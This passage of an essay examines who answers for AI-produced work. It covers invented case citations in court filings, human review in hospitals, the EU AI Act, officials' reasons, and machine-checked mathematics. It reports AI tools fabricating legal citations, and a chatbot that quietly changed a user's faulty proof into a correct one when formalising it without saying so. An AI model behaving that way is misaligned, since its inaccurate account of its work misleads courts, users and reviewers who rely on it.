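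The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide count at 712. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then. It also can't include fabrications that no judge noticed.

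In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

Penalties vary widely. In the entries that Charlotin recorded for late April and early May 2026, most people without a lawyer received only a warning, while lawyers often had to pay between $1,000 and $2,500. Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer who had cited five invented cases to pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

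### Why lawyers still file invented cases

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed such material. Ninety per cent of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could invent cases. Others had heavy caseloads, or trusted colleagues and staff who had used the tools.

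The figure of 90 per cent should be compared with small practices' share of the American legal profession. They dominate it, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. The explanation is still plausible, because a solo lawyer has no junior colleague to check the citations and no library department to call. Paying for a specialist tool does not remove the problem. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research systems that retrieve real documents.

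Ignorance and overwork do not explain every case. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. After the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

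Mike Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers in another case had filed a corrected brief that cited further invented cases. A sanction or a complaint can force someone to withdraw a filing, but it can't ensure that they read the decisions the filing cites.

The incentives to check are also weak, because skipping the check saves time immediately, while the penalty comes months later, if at all. The professional duty does not cover people who represent themselves. Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving such people in the same database, more than the 114 involving lawyers.

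Courts could prevent citations to nonexistent cases without relying on anyone's diligence. Software can look up every citation when a document arrives and return the document if a cited case does not exist. Such a check would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, as in Delaware, so someone would still have to read the decision. The lawyer's duty would then be to judge whether the case supports the argument.

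The duty still made clear who had to answer for the brief, although it did not make the brief accurate. When the other side in Delaware objected, everyone knew who had to respond, and the court knew whom to sanction when the response was inadequate.

### The moral crumple zone

It is fair to blame a lawyer who could have looked up the case in a few minutes, but signers with less control are in a different position. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

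One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on their mistakes, while Elish draws attention to the automation that had given them so few chances to practise.

The ward doctor is in a moral crumple zone if the hospital requires her to verify everything but she has twenty seconds per answer and cannot see the passages it is based on. The policy gives her no means of checking, so it mainly determines whom the hospital will blame. Blaming her also makes the next error more likely, because once she has accepted responsibility, the hospital and the seller have less reason to find out why the search returned the wrong guideline.

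Professionals could abuse this argument. A doctor who had plenty of time and could see the guideline might still claim that the system misled her. She should answer for missing an error if she could have found it with the time, information and authority she had. Otherwise, the people who set those conditions should answer for it, and she owes the patient only an honest account of what she did.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

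Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

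Neither article explicitly requires enough time for each decision, and neither generally requires a view independent of the output. An exception applies to systems that identify people at a distance, where at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Although the physicians in the Pakistani trial had trained for 20 hours, the planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. Awareness is therefore probably a weak safeguard, and a hospital would do better to measure how often its doctors catch planted errors in a safe test.

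Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 has become law. The content of the duty has not changed, but it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed purposes include systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not the research tools of lawyers in private practice. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time.

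### When review adds errors

Whether human review makes decisions more accurate depends on the system as well as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. She reviews 1,000 cases, first from a system that makes 50 errors and later from a better one that makes 10.

| | System with 50 errors | System with 10 errors |
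|---|---|---|
| Errors she misses (40%) | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs she overturns (2%) | 19 | 19.8 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 24 |

Review removes 11 errors from the weaker system's output but adds about 14 to the better system's, although the reviewer is equally good in both cases. The better system makes so few errors that her own mistakes outnumber them.

If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and w the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns, review improves accuracy only if

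e × c > (1 − e) × w

This reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system's error rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. Below that rate, the hospital would make fewer errors without her.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer replaces every error she catches with a correct answer, which Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists often did not do. She would probably also catch a smaller share of errors as they became rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for certain objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

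However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The system's errors might cause bleeding, while the reviewer's might only mean that a patient gets a second-choice antibiotic. Suppose each system error does five times as much harm as a reviewer error. Without review, the better system's 10 errors count as 50 units of harm. With review, the 4 missed errors count as 20 units and the 19.8 wrongly overturned outputs as 19.8, for a total of about 40. The hospital should therefore find out which errors its doctors introduce and how serious they are before it drops the review.

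### Accuracy and accountability as reasons for sign-off

The best argument for human sign-off on grounds of accuracy is that the doctor knows things the assistant doesn't. She has seen the patient, and may notice yellow skin or remember a fall that nobody entered in the record. Even a better model would lack facts that are missing from its input. But a reviewer without such information is only a second, possibly worse, judge of the same evidence, which is the best argument against sign-off. When GPT-4 alone outperformed radiologists who could see its advice, their involvement reduced accuracy.

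The argument from accountability does not depend on these numbers. A patient who bleeds after taking prescribed drugs can ask the doctor why she prescribed them to him, whether she considered his kidneys and what she would do differently. She can answer if she examined his case and could have refused to prescribe them, but someone who vouches for the AI assistant based on its overall record cannot. Because she signed the prescription, the patient also knows whom to ask and doesn't have to work out whether the error began with the hospital, the seller or the model's developer.

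The strongest reply is that patients should not suffer extra errors just so that there is someone to complain to. In the example with the better system, a thousand signatures led to 14 additional errors. The chief pharmacist could instead answer for the assistant as a whole, reopen any case a patient questions, and explain the decision after studying it. This seems right for routine decisions that need no information from outside the record. It is less convincing when a decision depends on facts that somebody has to gather at the time, because a review may come too late to find them.

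The hospital can also have the doctor sign off on decisions but not let her overturn the better system on her own. If she disagrees with it, she sends the case to a pharmacist. She would refer about 26 cases in 1,000, made up of the 6 errors she catches and about 20 correct outputs. If the pharmacist confirms all 6 errors and keeps 15 of the correct outputs, 4 missed errors and 5 wrong changes remain. That total of 9 is slightly lower than the 10 errors the system makes without review, and every patient still has a doctor who can answer for the decision. But the result depends on the pharmacist judging these cases well and the doctor having enough time to form a view worth referring.

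### Reasons that an official owns

The case for accountability is clearest in public decisions, because the people bound by them usually cannot go elsewhere. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, argues that generative AI threatens democracy less through inaccuracy than through binding decisions based on reasons that no identifiable person has to defend, revise or withdraw. Even a perfectly accurate rationale would be deficient if citizens could not call anyone to account for it.

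An official might refuse a disability benefit and send the claimant a letter, drafted by AI, that says she can walk 200 metres unaided. If the official relied on that claim, proof that she can't should change the decision. But if the official followed the system's recommendation, and the system added a plausible reason to the letter, her proof wouldn't address what decided her case, and the office could easily find another reason to refuse her.

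Officials have always signed text that other people wrote. Ministers read out speeches by their staff, and judges use drafts by their clerks. But a minister can ask the civil servant who drafted a policy why it makes an exception for farmers, and the civil servant can usually explain. A language model will give a fluent answer to the same question, but that answer may have nothing to do with how the exception got there. Still, where the words came from matters less than whether the official has made the reasons their own. An official who has checked an AI draft, changed what they disagreed with and can defend the rest has done so as fully as if they had written it.

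The thesis calls the opposite condition "answerability theater", in which signatures and procedures continue but nobody can defend the substance. Recent cases come close to this. In the Georgia case in which the prosecutor was suspended, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as parties using AI, and the Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Whoever signed each decision cannot have read the invented cases it relied on.

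A police officer in England gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, though it left the offender's sentence in place. Such a statement is supposed to give a person's own account, so checking each fact in it would not be enough. The court also needs to know that the witness chose to say it.

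*Unowned Reasons* would exclude AI-generated reasons from a decision when the institution cannot supply anyone able to defend them. This is a sound rule for refusing a benefit or sentencing an offender. It would be too strict if applied to every public act, since nobody needs a personal explanation of how software scheduled the bin collections.

Organisations can also prepare to answer before anyone complains. The University of Edinburgh's Making Systems Answer project, which Vallor and Vierkant worked on, has produced a handbook for this purpose and a prototype AI tool for dialogue between large organisations and the vulnerable people their systems affect. Such a tool might help the claimant find out what the office has on file, but she still needs an official who can say which fact decided her case and who has the authority to reverse the decision.

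## Research results and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that every claim needs someone to answer for it. The benefit claimant needs an official who can defend the decision, because it depends on facts and judgements she may dispute. A mathematical proof seems to need no such person, because if every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true whoever wrote the proof, and a computer can now check the steps.

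### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific authorship combines credit with responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of it. Accountability includes making sure that questions about the paper's accuracy are investigated and resolved. In 2023, the committee added that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, took the same position that year, adding that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities.

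FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference will allow such text for 2027 if the authors disclose it and remain fully responsible. AI systems still cannot be authors.

Suppose someone types an open problem into a chatbot and gets back a proof. That person can promise to be accountable for the proof but contributed almost nothing to it, and the model that produced it cannot make that promise. Under the ICMJE's criteria, a paper presenting the proof may therefore have no author. The person would probably also break a norm described in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group of nine scholars. The norm is that authors in mathematics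 should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians use it to write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics.

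The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even has a one-line proof on paper: 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). In Lean, the author states the theorem, using a definition of "even", and then supplies a step-by-step proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. If one step fails, for example because a plus sign should be a minus, the proof doesn't *compile*, meaning Lean rejects it. The kernel applies the same rules to everyone, and anyone who has the files can repeat the check.

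Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting its author, although they still rely on the kernel, which has had at least one serious bug. They also have to check that the proof adds no axioms (unproved assumptions) and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step.

A checked proof is another counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's claim that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe it until someone accepts responsibility for it. They could reply that Lean's developers have vouched for the kernel. That is true, but it makes the developers answerable only for the checker. The reader can accept this particular proof even though nobody is answerable for it.

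### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results", meaning those not rewritten in a language such as Lean, "could have issues".

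OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, and a sign error is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches. The withdrawals are therefore a reason to trust the formalised results more than the roughly 400 that were not formalised.

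The retraction was quick and public, and it covered the papers that depended on the error. In August, OpenAI had also accepted responsibility for earlier results, telling Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio agreed that OpenAI should be held to those standards.

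One of those standards is that authors can explain their proofs. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood almost any of the proofs. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with Lean code. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof did, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

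### What the checker leaves to people

Lean verifies that a formal proof proves a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If an author writes "natural numbers" instead, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but will reject every attempted proof, so the author will probably notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because its proof may compile and nobody may notice. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also worries more about wrongly translated theorems than about bugs in Lean.

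Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Anyone who called the whole paper "checked in Lean" would be using a successful check of one part to support a larger claim, as in Jing's history report.

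Mistakes can also go unnoticed in definitions. The company Axiom Math recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a real group, because the theorem would then be false. But a definition that is too broad could weaken the theorem and still leave it provable.

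The check may also be hard to repeat. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, and his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mathematicians without such a machine have to rely on someone else's report of the result.

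A written proof may be wrong even if the theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and its proof compiled. The Lean check therefore confirmed the theorem but did not test the user's argument.

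Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the lemma elsewhere, because nobody has checked the version they would cite.

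They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program could therefore do it for every text, but comparing one paper with its code may still be possible. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare this lemma with the Lean version, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

Translation errors could spread if mathematicians build on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists in formalisation support a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

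### Who explains a proof that nobody understands

A machine check does not show why a theorem is true or whether it matters. AGMAI asked mathematicians what AI companies should do about such results and received more than 600 replies. It recommends that companies credit earlier ideas, rewrite proofs in the normal style, and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the cost of each result. They should also report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls. If nobody understands a result yet, the company should help pay for mathematicians to study it but not direct their work.

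OpenAI followed part of this advice by publishing statistics on attempted problems and promising to fund workshops and conferences. But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for alternatives, and it released only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". AGMAI says that it only gives advice and that each company is responsible for its own decisions.

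The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) rejected the release altogether. AHM (2026) calls publishing over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It notes that AGMAI had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The complaint about scholarship is fair, since OpenAI left most of the explaining to others. But AHM also denies that the release advances mathematics, which is hard to accept because the release includes a checked proof of a conjecture that specialists had spent years on.

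### Authors on video

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors answerable for their papers again. Its committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The committee also feared a flood of mediocre papers. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. After what it calls intense debates, it voted for several experimental rules.

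In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow comments on each of them.

| Rule | Committee's reason | Fortnow's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Authors are human and named | They should stand behind their work | Agrees that someone must take responsibility |
| At most five papers per author | Reviewers need time to discuss each paper | May hurt students with a productive adviser |
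| Submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Some authors may hold work back |
| An author explains the paper on video | Shows that the authors understand it | May disadvantage people who are not native speakers of English |

Even with the limit, STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. There might have been more without the limit.

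In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with the speaker visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and they may not use the talk to correct the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This is hard to reconcile with STOC's promise in the call for papers that the written submission "remains the primary object of review". It also makes Fortnow's worry about language more serious, since a halting talk could lead reviewers to reject a correct and important paper.

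A recording is also a limited test of answerability, because viewers can't interrupt the speaker with questions. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, although Fortnow thinks reviewers would easily notice. If the committee is inclined to accept a paper, a short live interview would test more directly whether its authors can answer questions.

Authors may use AI for the research itself but must disclose any substantive use. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what reviewers should do with this information, given that authors are already accountable and reviewers should look for errors in every paper. A bare statement that the authors used AI would help little. But if they disclosed that a model wrote a particular proof and none of them had checked it by hand, reviewers would know where to look first and what to ask.

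### Claims without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, because an empirical paper describes evidence gathered elsewhere, whereas a complete formal proof contains everything needed to check it. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improved students' performance. It was cited hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about unreliable findings, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Software can recalculate a paper's statistics, but it cannot tell from the paper whether a test measured learning or whether the groups of students were comparable. Readers who doubt a paper's evidence need someone who can produce the data, explain how it was collected and withdraw the claim if it fails.

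The nearest substitute for a proof checker is for other researchers to repeat the work. *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge* (Granata, 2025) proposes independent verification of AI-assisted claims and rules for when they require replication. But replication takes time and money, and people can disagree about whether a second study was close enough to the first. Granata also excludes fields without shared standards for settling claims. Historians, for example, cannot rerun the past to test an explanation, so whoever proposes one has to show that it fits the documents and defend it against rival explanations.

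The hospital assistant's sentence about the two drugs is an empirical claim as well. The hospital could write its guidelines in a formal language and have a program prove that each answer follows from them. This would catch answers that go beyond the guidelines but could not show that a guideline is true, so the chief pharmacist would still have to answer for the studies behind it.
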